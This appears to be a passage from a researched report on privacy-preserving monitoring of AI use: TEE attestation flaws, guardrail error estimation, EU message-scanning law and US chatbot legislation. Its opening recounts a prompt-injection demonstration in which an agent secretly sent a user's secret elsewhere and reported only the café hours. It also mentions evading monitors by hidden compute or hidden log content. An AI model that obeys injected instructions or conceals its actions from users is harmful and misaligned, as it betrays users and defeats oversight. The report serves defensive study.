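In one demonstration, a user asked an agent for a café's opening hours. The web page contained a prompt injection telling the agent to send the user's secret to another address. The agent sent it and told the user only the opening hours. CORDE did not stop the leak, but the log recorded what the agent had sent and where.

Shiina and colleagues then ran 723 tasks in which an agent used simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Logging raised the average time per task from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, an increase of 0.44%. Each log entry took about 43 milliseconds. All 13,402 outgoing requests matched an entry in the log.

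CORDE could settle one doubt about Private Safety Processing, because its log would show a customer exactly what the provider had received. A customer planning an attack might also use the log to learn which prompts to avoid. The safeguard depends on someone reading the log, and the test tasks produced more than 18 entries each. A provider could also hide information in an innocent-looking entry, though Shiina and colleagues assume that it would not risk this, since the entry would remain available for later examination.

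### The chip maker and side channels

A hospital that used any of these systems would still have to trust the chip maker, because anyone with access to the maker's certifying keys could produce a valid statement about a program that had never run. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of TEEs to accept and hopes that open chip designs will make the rest of the hardware easier to check.

The risk is greater when the company that runs a service also certifies its hardware. Apple does both for Private Cloud Compute, the service behind its AI features, which runs on Apple's own chips. OpenPcc argues that these roles should be separate. Operators can separate them by using chips from Intel, AMD or Nvidia. This protects users from a dishonest operator, but not from a chip maker that cooperates with its government.

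TEEs can also leak information about the hidden data through side channels, such as timing or patterns of memory use. Researchers have found many such weaknesses, and someone with physical access to a chip has more ways to attack it. Chipmakers have patched some of these flaws, but others result from features that make the processor fast.

Encrypted traffic can also leak information through its size and timing, which AEGIS does not disguise. Xie and colleagues warn that a router's operator could use these to reconstruct text from a model's answer. They suggest padding the messages to hide their size but have not built this.

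### Flaws in Meta's Private Processing

Mistakes in the software around a TEE can defeat the protection without any attack on the chip. Meta built Private Processing to let WhatsApp users summarise their messages with AI. In *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that only the people in a conversation can access its messages, "not even Meta or WhatsApp". Before launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the system. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Trail of Bits, 2025) lists 28 problems from a 12-week review, eight of them high-severity.

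One of the eight undermined attestation because the system loaded some configuration settings after the chip had taken its measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to add code that recorded every message. Users' phones would still have accepted the attestation, because the measurement would not have changed.

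Another flaw came from leaving out the random number in step 3 above. An attacker who broke into one TEE could have saved its signed statement and reused it indefinitely to impersonate the service. The reviewers also found that the system did not verify the attestation of its GPUs.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly addressed four. The other eight were minor, and Meta gave reasons for leaving them. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features but expects other systems to contain similar mistakes.

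NCC Group (2025) reviewed the same system separately and cautioned that no such review "could ever be exhaustive". Its review produced 21 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Meta has since updated its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in March and October 2026, so the 2025 reviews may not cover everything now in use.

### Estimating a guardrail's errors when nobody may read the text

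Even a flawless TEE can run a poor classifier. Companies usually measure a guardrail's errors by having people read a sample of its decisions, but private monitoring rules this out. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft project, tested using a second model to predict which decisions were wrong.

They ran three open guardrails on 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. The datasets already had correct labels, so the researchers could see where each guardrail was right or wrong. To imitate the move to unfamiliar private text, they trained the second model on 12 of the datasets and had it judge the guardrail's decisions on the remaining one. They repeated this for each dataset.

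| Guardrail | Guardrail's decisions that were correct | Judged correctly by GPT-5.4 | Judged correctly by Phi-4 | Judged correctly from fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% | 76% | 72% |

Trusting the guardrail every time would produce the percentages in the first column. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, did considerably better. The table shows the best of its three set-ups. Phi-4 is a smaller open model that could in principle run inside the same TEE as the guardrail, though Faulkner and colleagues did not test this.

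For the last column, the second model received a noisy fingerprint instead of text. The fingerprint is a string of ones and zeros that roughly indicates a text's meaning after software has removed personal details. This gave little or no improvement.

The guardrails missed between 46% and 59% of the texts they should have flagged, and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the others. These rates are averages over test datasets, many of which consist of attacks, so they are a poor guide to how often a guardrail would err on a hospital's ordinary prompts.

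CorrectGuard can't supply that figure either. The second models' confidence scores differed from their actual accuracy by at least about 20 percentage points. The scores were more useful for ranking decisions. An operator willing to accept a 10% error rate could have approved between 24% and 36% of a guardrail's decisions automatically and sent the rest to a stronger automated check. With fingerprints, the share approved automatically fell to 14% for one guardrail and below 2% for the other two.

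### The case for private monitoring

Some interest in these methods comes from people who want governments to restrict dangerous AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has proposed an international agreement to limit the training of AI models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers by its governance team for a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. One explores ways to verify limits on AI research, including automated reviews that involve a person only when necessary. Another presents a way to detect AI training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading its data. A third proposes recording fingerprints of all the data entering or leaving a data centre, so that inspectors could check the data later without either side trusting the other's processors.

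Countries are unlikely to keep an agreement on AI unless they can check that their rivals are keeping it too. Reading everyone's conversations would be one way to check, but Gloria Z considers the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible outcomes. She argued for trusted execution environments (TEEs) in particular, in an essay written during a fellowship with a team at MIRI. The essay does not necessarily represent MIRI's views.

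With TEEs, the rules could instead require every prompt to pass through a safety classifier. Inspectors would verify that the classifier was running but would not see the prompts. Customers will pay for privacy, so AI companies already have a reason to develop much of the technology.

Gloria Z acknowledges a large gap in this plan. A data centre could run the approved program in one TEE and an unmonitored model beside it. If a data centre with 10,000 GPUs hid 1% of its computing power, that 1% would take about 100 days to reach a training limit in MIRI's proposed agreement.

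### Whether signed scopes prevent wider surveillance

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* warned that such systems would make it "drastically easier to get government surveillance of everyone". The reader compared them with measures to protect children online, which they said have already attracted agencies that want to spy on everyone. Another reader objected that companies had spent decades using TEEs to restrict what people could do with their own devices.

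A comment on the other side pointed out that people already tell ordinary chatbots a lot about themselves, with little to protect them except the company's fear of whistleblowers. Attestation would protect them better. But one comment in favour of strict controls gave the critics some support. It described a future in which every advanced new GPU would run only approved software, much as Apple controls which apps run on an iPhone.

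Signed scopes address the part of the objection about companies. An AI company that wanted to extend its monitor from bioweapons to political opinions would need the hospital's signature, so the hospital would know about the change and could refuse. BlindBox hides the list of forbidden strings from users, so they have no chance to notice or refuse such a change. Signed scopes restrict only the monitor in the TEE, however, and a company with another copy of the text could search it for anything.

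Signatures protect much less against a government. A law could require AI companies to include certain searches in every Plan, and a customer who refused to sign would lose the service. Consumers would probably see the Plan as one more set of terms to accept. The person who writes a prompt may not be asked at all, since the hospital would sign for its employees and might want a broader search than they would.

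The privacy protections could also make such a law easier to pass. A legislator who wants to scan everyone's conversations has to explain who will read them, and with a TEE the legislator could answer that nobody will. People could still lose an account or face an investigation because of the verdict. If the law also required companies to publish their Plans, outsiders could at least see which searches the government had ordered.

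## The European Union's proposal to scan private messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging companies to search private conversations for evidence of child sexual abuse. Opponents call it Chat Control. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on the text before it becomes law, and at the start of December 2026 they were still negotiating. In the meantime a series of temporary laws has let companies scan messages voluntarily, on condition that they publish how often their scanners are wrong.

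### What the Commission proposed in 2022

Under the proposal, a company that stores users' files or carries their messages would first assess the risk that people would use its service for child abuse and take steps to reduce that risk. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The order would require the company to scan for up to two years, or one year when looking for grooming. It could cover everyone on the service, including people under no suspicion.

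An order could apply to three kinds of content, which need different scanners:

- **Known material** consists of pictures and videos that someone has already confirmed as abuse. The scanner calculates a hash of each picture and looks for it in a database. Unlike an ordinary hash, Microsoft's PhotoDNA gives similar pictures similar codes, so it can recognise a picture that someone has resized.
- **New material** is not in any database, so a classifier has to judge the picture itself.
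- **Grooming** means that an adult approaches a child online with the intention of sexually abusing them. To find it, software usually has to analyse written conversations.

The Commission also wanted a new EU centre in The Hague, near the police agency Europol. The centre would offer companies free detection software and maintain the databases that scanners search. It would also receive the companies' reports, discard the obviously unfounded ones and forward the rest to the police.

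### Scanning on the user's device

WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to a message. The companies' servers relay messages but cannot decrypt them.

The proposal left the choice of technology to companies but did not exempt encrypted services. In practice, an encrypted service would have to check messages on the phone, before encrypting or after decrypting them. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes this method, called client-side scanning, as part of the original plan. In theory, a server could check the messages instead, using either homomorphic encryption, which is slow, or a trusted execution environment (TEE) that could decrypt them.

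For known images, client-side scanning could work like this:

1. The app downloads a protected list of hashes.
2. When the user attaches a photo, the app calculates its hash and compares it with the list.
3. If nothing matches, the app encrypts the photo and sends it as usual.
4. If there is a match, the app reports it to the company or an authority, possibly with a copy of the photo.

Encryption would still protect a message from anyone who intercepted it. But users could no longer assume that only the recipient would learn what they had sent, because their own phone might report it.

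### The temporary exemption for voluntary scanning

Some companies were scanning messages long before the Commission's proposal. According to the regulation now in force, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), only the GDPR governed this scanning until December 2020. A change in telecoms law then brought webmail and messaging services under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 so that companies could continue scanning, and later extended it to 3 April 2026.

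In December 2025 the Commission asked to extend the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive by two years. The Council supported this without changes, but talks with Parliament failed on 16 March (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy directive derogation fail*, 2026). Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). Parliament had proposed a narrower exemption, ending in August 2027, that would have let companies look for grooming or new material only after receiving a concrete report, for example from a user.

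The exemption expired on 3 April. The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. They blamed the EU for leaving them without legal certainty.

Parliament reversed itself on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, describes a chaotic vote under a rarely used procedure, and an exception for encrypted messages that satisfied neither side. The new regulation applies until 3 April 2028. It allows companies to scan for all three kinds of content but sets conditions:

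- It excludes audio and any communication "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out checking a message on the phone just before the app encrypts it.
- Software that scans text may detect patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to deduce what the conversation is about.
- A person must confirm new material or suspected grooming before the company reports it. The regulation does not require this for known material.
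- The company must delete data immediately if it finds nothing suspicious, and otherwise within 12 months at most.
- It must tell users about the scanning, handle their complaints and publish a yearly report that includes false positives.

The condition on text is hard to apply to grooming. The regulation's suggested indicators include an age difference and the likely involvement of a child, but a classifier that didn't analyze the subject of a conversation would probably miss a lot of grooming or flag many innocent chats.

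### Where the permanent law stood in December 2026

Both Parliament and the Council have moved away from the Commission's plan. Parliament's 2023 position accepted detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval. The Council's November 2025 position dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. In *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, Tsai (2025) quotes a campaign website's objection that the Council's text would still reward or penalise companies according to whether they scanned "voluntarily".

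By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted messages out of the law, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), which draws on leaked documents. They could still change this before the text is final.

The remaining dispute is mainly about unencrypted messages. In *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, Meister (2026) describes a choice between letting companies voluntarily scan all their users' messages, which the Council wants, and requiring them to scan suspects' messages. Compulsory scanning would therefore affect far fewer people than voluntary scanning.

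Governments also disagree with one another about what voluntary scanning should cover. According to a German diplomatic cable from 18 November, summarised in the anoni.net article, at least nine countries wanted it to cover known material, new material and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known material. France and Hungary considered grooming non-negotiable. Parliament wanted searches for known material only, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that Parliament would not yield because any text permitting mass surveillance would fail in court.

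A sixth round of political talks at the end of September produced no agreement on scanning private chats, as Rudl reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, then considered taking the matter to the leaders of Parliament's political groups, but denied having contacted them. The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a new mandate on 2 December, before another round of talks on 8 December.

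For now, companies may scan unencrypted messages, and the detection orders proposed in 2022 are not law. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption will continue until April 2028.

### What the companies' figures show

The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) compiles the results that five companies reported from their scanning in 2023 and 2024. These results concern users or content in the EU.

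| Company | Identified as abuse, 2023 and 2024 | Reported error rate, 2023 and 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,558 and 1,824 items | 1.14% and 0.54% | A hash match that a reviewer did not confirm |
| LinkedIn | 2 items and 1 item | 0% and 0% | An account restriction reversed on appeal |
| Meta | 3.6 million and 1.5 million items | 0.32% and 0.12% | An item restored and the action against the account reversed |
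| Microsoft | Over 9,000 and over 5,800 items | Not calculated | – |
| Yubo, a social app | 7,720 and 4,484 cases | 20% and 13% | A case flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |

The rates are not comparable. Google's covers only hash matching, although the company also uses AI classifiers to find new material. Meta's depends on users appealing. In 2023, users appealed decisions on about 254,500 items, and Meta restored about 11,600 of them, or 4.6%. Innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all flagged items is probably lower than 4.6%. But it is probably higher than Meta's 0.32%, which treats every decision that nobody appealed as correct.

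Only Yubo supplied separate figures for the harder tasks of detecting new material and detecting grooming. One in five of its software's flags was wrong in 2023, and about one in eight was wrong in 2024. These figures come from a single app, and another company's error rate could be higher or lower.

All these percentages describe errors among flagged items or cases. Calculating how often a scanner flags innocent messages also requires the total number of messages it checked, and only LinkedIn and Microsoft reported such totals. LinkedIn checked over 24 million images and videos from the EU in 2024 and found one abusive image. Microsoft's scanners identified roughly one item in 370,000 worldwide. When abuse is this rare, even a tiny error rate can produce many false alarms. The figures also don't show how much abuse the scanners missed.

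A correct match can still point to an innocent person. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, reports that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because someone had hijacked the suspects' social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. The scanners had flagged the material, and a prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it. Google's way of counting errors would miss such cases, because a reviewer would rightly confirm that the picture showed abuse.

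### What happened after the reports

Companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that passes them on to the police. Its reports concerning the EU contained 5.24 million images, videos and other files in 2022 and 2.65 million in 2024. Over the same period, grooming reports rose from 7,691 to 106,069. More grooming, better detection or more reporting could each explain part of the increase.

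The results of these reports are much harder to determine. Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* quotes the Commission's admission that it could not establish "a clear link" between convictions and companies' reports. Germany and Spain had not supplied usable figures on convictions. The Commission also concluded that its data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the scanning was proportionate, but that nothing indicated it was disproportionate.

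Breyer, a former member of Parliament for Germany's Pirate Party and a prominent opponent of the law, calls this a logical fallacy. He is right that missing data cannot justify a permanent law, but missing data cannot show that scanning is useless either. Convictions are also only one measure of its usefulness, since a report may lead police to a child who is still being abused.

Breyer also cites an error rate of 50–75%, which he attributes to German police and a former EU commissioner. That is far higher than the rates Google and Meta reported, but the figures may measure different things. A company usually checks whether a picture matches its database or breaks its rules, while the police check whether someone has committed a crime.

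### The case for scanning

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, argued in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. Matching reveals little about ordinary photos, because a picture outside the database produces no report. It can also help people whose abuse ended long ago. The temporary regulation notes that images of victims may circulate for years, and that sharing them harms the victims again.

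Matching cannot find a child whose abuse nobody has yet discovered. A coalition of child-rights groups, quoted by the children's network Eurochild, therefore wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. The Commission's representative said in the November talks that legal uncertainty kept some companies from searching at scale across the EU.

Police also rely on the reports. When Parliament rejected the extension in March, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the IWF told the Irish government on 2 December that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators agreed "without delay".

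The evidence is much better for known images than for the other two kinds of content. Wilde therefore proposes that the law treat the two forms of detection separately and require a credible plan for validating the software before anyone uses it to look for new material.

### Objections from regulators and security researchers

In a joint opinion in July 2022, the EU's data-protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the proposal could lead to indiscriminate scanning of almost all electronic communications. They wanted lawmakers to remove grooming detection, and thought the proposal might put ordinary people at greater risk than the criminals it was meant to catch.

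*Bugs in Our Pockets*, by Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, is the best-known technical objection, though it predates the proposal. It was published in 2021, after Apple announced a plan to check photos on iPhones before uploading them to iCloud. The 14 researchers, including the encryption pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, argued that client-side scanning is bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. Unlike a wiretap, which normally targets a suspect, the scanner would run on every phone and could reach private files that the owner had never sent to anyone.

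They also doubted that it would catch determined criminals. Someone who has the scanner on their own phone can study how it works and alter pictures until they no longer match. An attacker could create a harmless-looking picture that does match and send it to someone to get them into trouble. The scanner also adds software to the phone that could contain security flaws.

Most of this applies to encrypted services, which the negotiators have provisionally left out. Scientists still object to the rest of the plan. Breyer (2026) reported on 1 December, in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

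### Whether a scanner could search for something else

The Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, a page from NCMEC, lists opponents' concern that detection technology could be used to censor unrelated content. This is technically possible with hash matching, because the scanner only compares codes and cannot distinguish a code for an abuse image from one for a political cartoon. Whoever controls the database can change what the scanner flags without changing the software.

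Hash matching transfers easily to other subjects. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. They did this openly, so it is not an example of a government secretly redirecting a scanner. A grooming classifier would take more work to adapt, because someone would have to train it on new examples.

The safeguards against such a change are therefore mostly legal and organisational. The temporary regulation permits scanning for the "sole purpose" of detecting, reporting and removing child sexual abuse. But it requires human confirmation only for new material and grooming, so a company could report a match with a wrongly added hash before anyone there had looked at the picture. Some companies have people check matches and verify the hashes they use. Outsiders would struggle to audit the database, since the hashes do not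 show what the pictures are and the originals are illegal to possess.

Apple's plan included a stronger check, which was to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries, so that no government could add one alone. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to the campaign group Heat Initiative, it argued that scanning for one type of content makes bulk surveillance possible and could create demand for searches of other types. Apple had designed the safeguards itself, so its change of mind carries some weight, although it also had a commercial interest in being known for privacy.

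### Whether the texts cover AI chat services

The temporary regulation mentions artificial intelligence only as a tool for analysing messages. It applies to "number-independent interpersonal communications services", such as messaging, webmail and internet calls. EU telecoms law defines interpersonal services as those that let a limited number of people exchange information directly and choose who receives it. A conversation between one person and an AI model probably falls outside this definition. Group chats that include an AI assistant are a less clear case, because people's messages to each other would be covered unless they were end-to-end encrypted.

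If a chatbot falls outside the definition, its provider does not need this exemption to scan conversations, though the GDPR still applies. The 2022 proposal is broader because it also covers companies that store users' content. A chatbot provider that keeps uploaded pictures might count as one, but the Commission wrote the proposal six months before ChatGPT appeared and did not address the question.

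## Chatbot laws and proposals for regulators to monitor AI use

American states are writing laws specifically about chatbots. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), from the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that by September twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a human relationship. Three of those laws were in effect, and the other nine start in 2027.

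Laws on AI use can impose four different duties, and only some of them require anyone new to read a conversation.

| Duty | Example | Who else has to read the text |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Nobody at first, but a regulator can ask for the logs |
| Detect certain content | California's SB 243 | Nobody, if software does the checking |
| Report it to an authority | California's proposed PAUSE Act | Nobody for yearly totals. For an individual case, the authority and probably a reviewer |
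| Let an outsider inspect | California's September 2026 law on chatbots and children | Depends on whether the inspector tests the chatbot or reads users' conversations |

### Keeping logs

The EU AI Act, Europe's main law on artificial intelligence, explicitly requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first, but probably not the invented hospital's letter-writing assistant.

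Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Under Articles 19 and 26, suppliers and organisations that use these systems must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Regulators can demand the supplier's logs if they give reasons.

The Act does not generally require those logs to contain full prompts. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the input that produced a match. A hospital could therefore record when its triage system ran, what it recommended and whether it failed, without copying every patient's notes. However, storing everything would be easier and might seem legally safer.

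These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

A New Jersey bill, A5607, would instead limit how long companies keep conversations, generally to two years (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). A company could still delete conversations immediately, but the limit is about 24 times as long as the 30 days for which Anthropic stores conversations with its most capable models.

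Logs can also record who has looked at the data. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963*, a proposal to license certain chatbots, would require companies to encrypt stored data and keep "detailed access logs". If those logs recorded which employees opened conversations, they would help users more than expose them.

### Detecting signs of suicide or self-harm

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in effect since 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service or a business's own operations, so it would probably not cover the hospital's assistant.

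A company may offer a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring people to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The company has to recognise such messages, but nobody has to read them, because the chatbot already processes each message to answer it and software can display a helpline number automatically.

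An operator could hire an outside guardrail company to do the checking, which would add a reader. SB 243 neither requires nor forbids this.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report describing their protocols and counting their crisis referrals. The report must not contain "any identifiers or personal information about users". The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises that companies will need logs good enough to count the referrals and document the required responses. A company could keep a running count without storing any conversations, but it would probably keep more data if it wanted to prove the count was right.

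The California Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft describes two requirements that the final law does not include: regular audits by third parties and a count of how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user or the chatbot had raised them.

Washington State's HB 2225, which takes effect in 2027, also covers companion chatbots. The March version of the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists it as signed by the governor and marks it for harm detection, which covers "protocols for detecting harmful content and responding to it". The state's attorney general and individual users can enforce the law. As in California, a company can detect and respond to a crisis without showing the conversation to another person.

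### New Jersey's liability bill

A5607 could lead to more monitoring than either of those laws. It would make companies responsible for ensuring that using a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user". They would be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. Users could sue for damages, and breaking the bill's specific requirements could cost $5,000 per violation.

Lawmakers introduced the bill on 5 October 2026, and a committee approved it two weeks later with five votes in favour. As of mid-November, a second committee had yet to consider it and the full Assembly had not voted on it.

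The bill follows a model written by three campaign groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) does not require companies to scan conversations. But a company that has to pay for every injury its chatbot causes has a strong reason to look for users in danger, and a reason to keep their conversations in case it needs them in court.

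Monitoring would not excuse a company under A5607, so it would help only if it prevented injuries. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, might reward monitoring more directly. It would fine AI companies $20,000 each time they failed to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would allow them to argue in their defense that they had made reasonable efforts. A record of scanning every conversation would be useful evidence of those efforts.

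Winters and colleagues included several privacy protections in the model bill:

- Companies could not sell conversations or use them to choose advertisements.
- They would need an adult's explicit consent to train a model on that person's conversations, and could not train on a child's at all.
- Government bodies would need a wiretap warrant to make a company hand over conversations.
- Users could download any of their own conversations that the company had kept.

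These protections still allow a lot of inspection. The model's limits on profiling do not apply when a company processes conversations for user safety. Its ban on sales does not cover sending text to another company that processes it on the provider's behalf, so an outside inspection service could still receive every prompt. The warrant rule applies when the government compels a company to hand over text, but it does not clearly stop the company from doing so voluntarily.

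The model also defines a chatbot provider as anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot. The hospital would probably count as one, since it gives its staff an assistant. Giella likewise reports that A5607 would cover customer-service and productivity chatbots and the businesses that offer them. A hospital worried about liability might add another scanner, which would send Helen Marsh's diagnosis through one more company.

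One clause in the model bill could discourage designs that protect privacy. It forbids companies from implying that a chatbot's answers are equivalent to a licensed professional's, and counts any claim that a conversation is confidential as a violation. This makes sense for a chatbot posing as a lawyer, but read literally, it could also prevent a company from advertising that its trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps conversations confidential.

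### Reporting a conversation to the authorities

The state can learn about a particular user from a report on that individual, but not from a yearly total. Gluck and Fryc's March table has a code for a duty to make emergency reports to the police, but none of the 18 bills listed is marked with it. The table covers only bills that had passed at least one chamber, so bills at an earlier stage could have included such a duty.

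Under California's proposed Protective AI Use Safety and Escalation (PAUSE) Act, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) described it in April, companies would have to monitor conversations with every companion chatbot they offer in the state. When the system detected a "credible crisis expression", the chatbot would interrupt the conversation. The California Assembly's analysis defines these expressions as statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others.

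Companies would also have to publish a policy that covers suspending accounts and "notifying appropriate contacts or authorities". This wording appears to let each company decide when to notify someone. A family member or police officer who received a useful warning would learn at least part of what the user had written. The yearly report to the state would still exclude personal information.

Some companies already report users without a law telling them to. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens when ChatGPT users appear to be planning violence:

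1. Automated systems, including classifiers and lists of blocked terms, look for signs of danger in what users write and how they behave.
2. Trained staff assess the flagged account or conversation. They can read the surrounding messages and look for patterns over time.
3. The staff dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation.
4. If the investigation finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

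OpenAI does not require a user to name a target, a weapon and a time before it contacts the police, because a dangerous person may never mention all three. This flexibility could save lives, but it makes it harder for users to predict which conversations might be reported. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI does not describe a way to contest a police referral, and a user might not know that one had occurred.

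When a conversation involves self-harm, ChatGPT suggests crisis services and encourages the user to talk to someone they trust. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may notify the parent after its system and human reviewers find signs of acute distress, but it does not share the conversation itself.

The post gives no figures for flagged conversations, human reviews, mistakes or police referrals, so readers cannot tell from it how many innocent people's conversations OpenAI's staff read for each real threat they find.

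### How many flags would be false

A calculation with invented numbers shows why that ratio matters. Suppose people have a billion AI conversations a day and one in a million is dangerous. Suppose also that a scanner catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| Type of conversation | Conversations per day | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 990 |
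| Harmless | 999,999,000 | 999,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,989 |

The scanner would miss only ten dangerous conversations a day, but almost every flag would be a false positive. The chance that a flagged conversation is really dangerous is

$$\frac{990}{990 + 999{,}999} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. The scanner itself is quite accurate. The false flags outnumber the true ones because there are so many more harmless conversations to get wrong.

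Reviewers would have to read about a million conversations a day to find the 990 dangerous ones. At two minutes each, this would take roughly 4,200 people working eight hours every day. A person who had three harmless conversations a day would be falsely flagged once a year on average. Nurses, crime novelists and security engineers would probably be flagged more often.

The hypothetical false positive rate may also be too low. In the HE-Guardrail tests, Llama Guard wrongly refused 1.83% of harmless prompts, about 18 times the hypothetical rate. A scanner built to find only imminent threats might do better. The true share of dangerous conversations is also unknown.

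A second scanner could considerably reduce how much reviewers have to read. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, checking the flagged conversations again would leave about 980 dangerous ones and 1,000 harmless ones, which reviewers could manage. In practice, both scanners would probably wrongly flag many of the same texts, such as a violent scene in a novel, so the improvement would be smaller.

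Under OpenAI's published practice, its own reviewers would read the false flags. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's staff would read them. An outside inspection service might use its own employees. If a law required companies to forward every flag without checking it, the police would receive about a million reports a day.

SB 243 avoids this problem because its response can be automatic. A student who asks about suicide for an essay might see an unneeded helpline number, but no one would read the question. The same scanner can therefore be fairly harmless under one law and very intrusive under another.

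### Why lawmakers want monitoring, and the privacy objections

Lawmakers are responding to deaths that families and politicians connect to chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, the New York bill's sponsor, wanted to prevent deaths like that of the teenager Adam Raine. The state Assembly passed the bill unanimously despite significant opposition from technology and business groups. When California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he referred to "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech" (quoted in Rogers, 2026).

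The California Assembly's analysis of the PAUSE Act cites mental health practitioners who have seen users become delusional or harm themselves or others after their condition apparently worsened as they used a companion chatbot. It also mentions a wave of lawsuits from families. These cases are a good reason to require some response when a user is in danger, but a lawsuit's claims do not prove that the chatbot caused a death. The cases also do not show how often monitoring would have prevented one.

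Privacy campaigners disagree about the New Jersey bill. EPIC testified for it, arguing that it would limit companies' ability to exploit users' personal data. EPIC also supports the strict liability because it believes the major companies "will not voluntarily prioritize user safety over profits". The quotation is from EPIC's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?*, which links to an article of the same title by Reclaim the Net, a website that covers online privacy and censorship.

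EPIC mainly worries that companies will use conversations to advertise, build profiles or train models, and the bill addresses those uses directly. It does less about companies that read conversations to reduce their legal risk. A user who tells a chatbot about depression may object to both uses, and might stop asking for help if either seemed likely.

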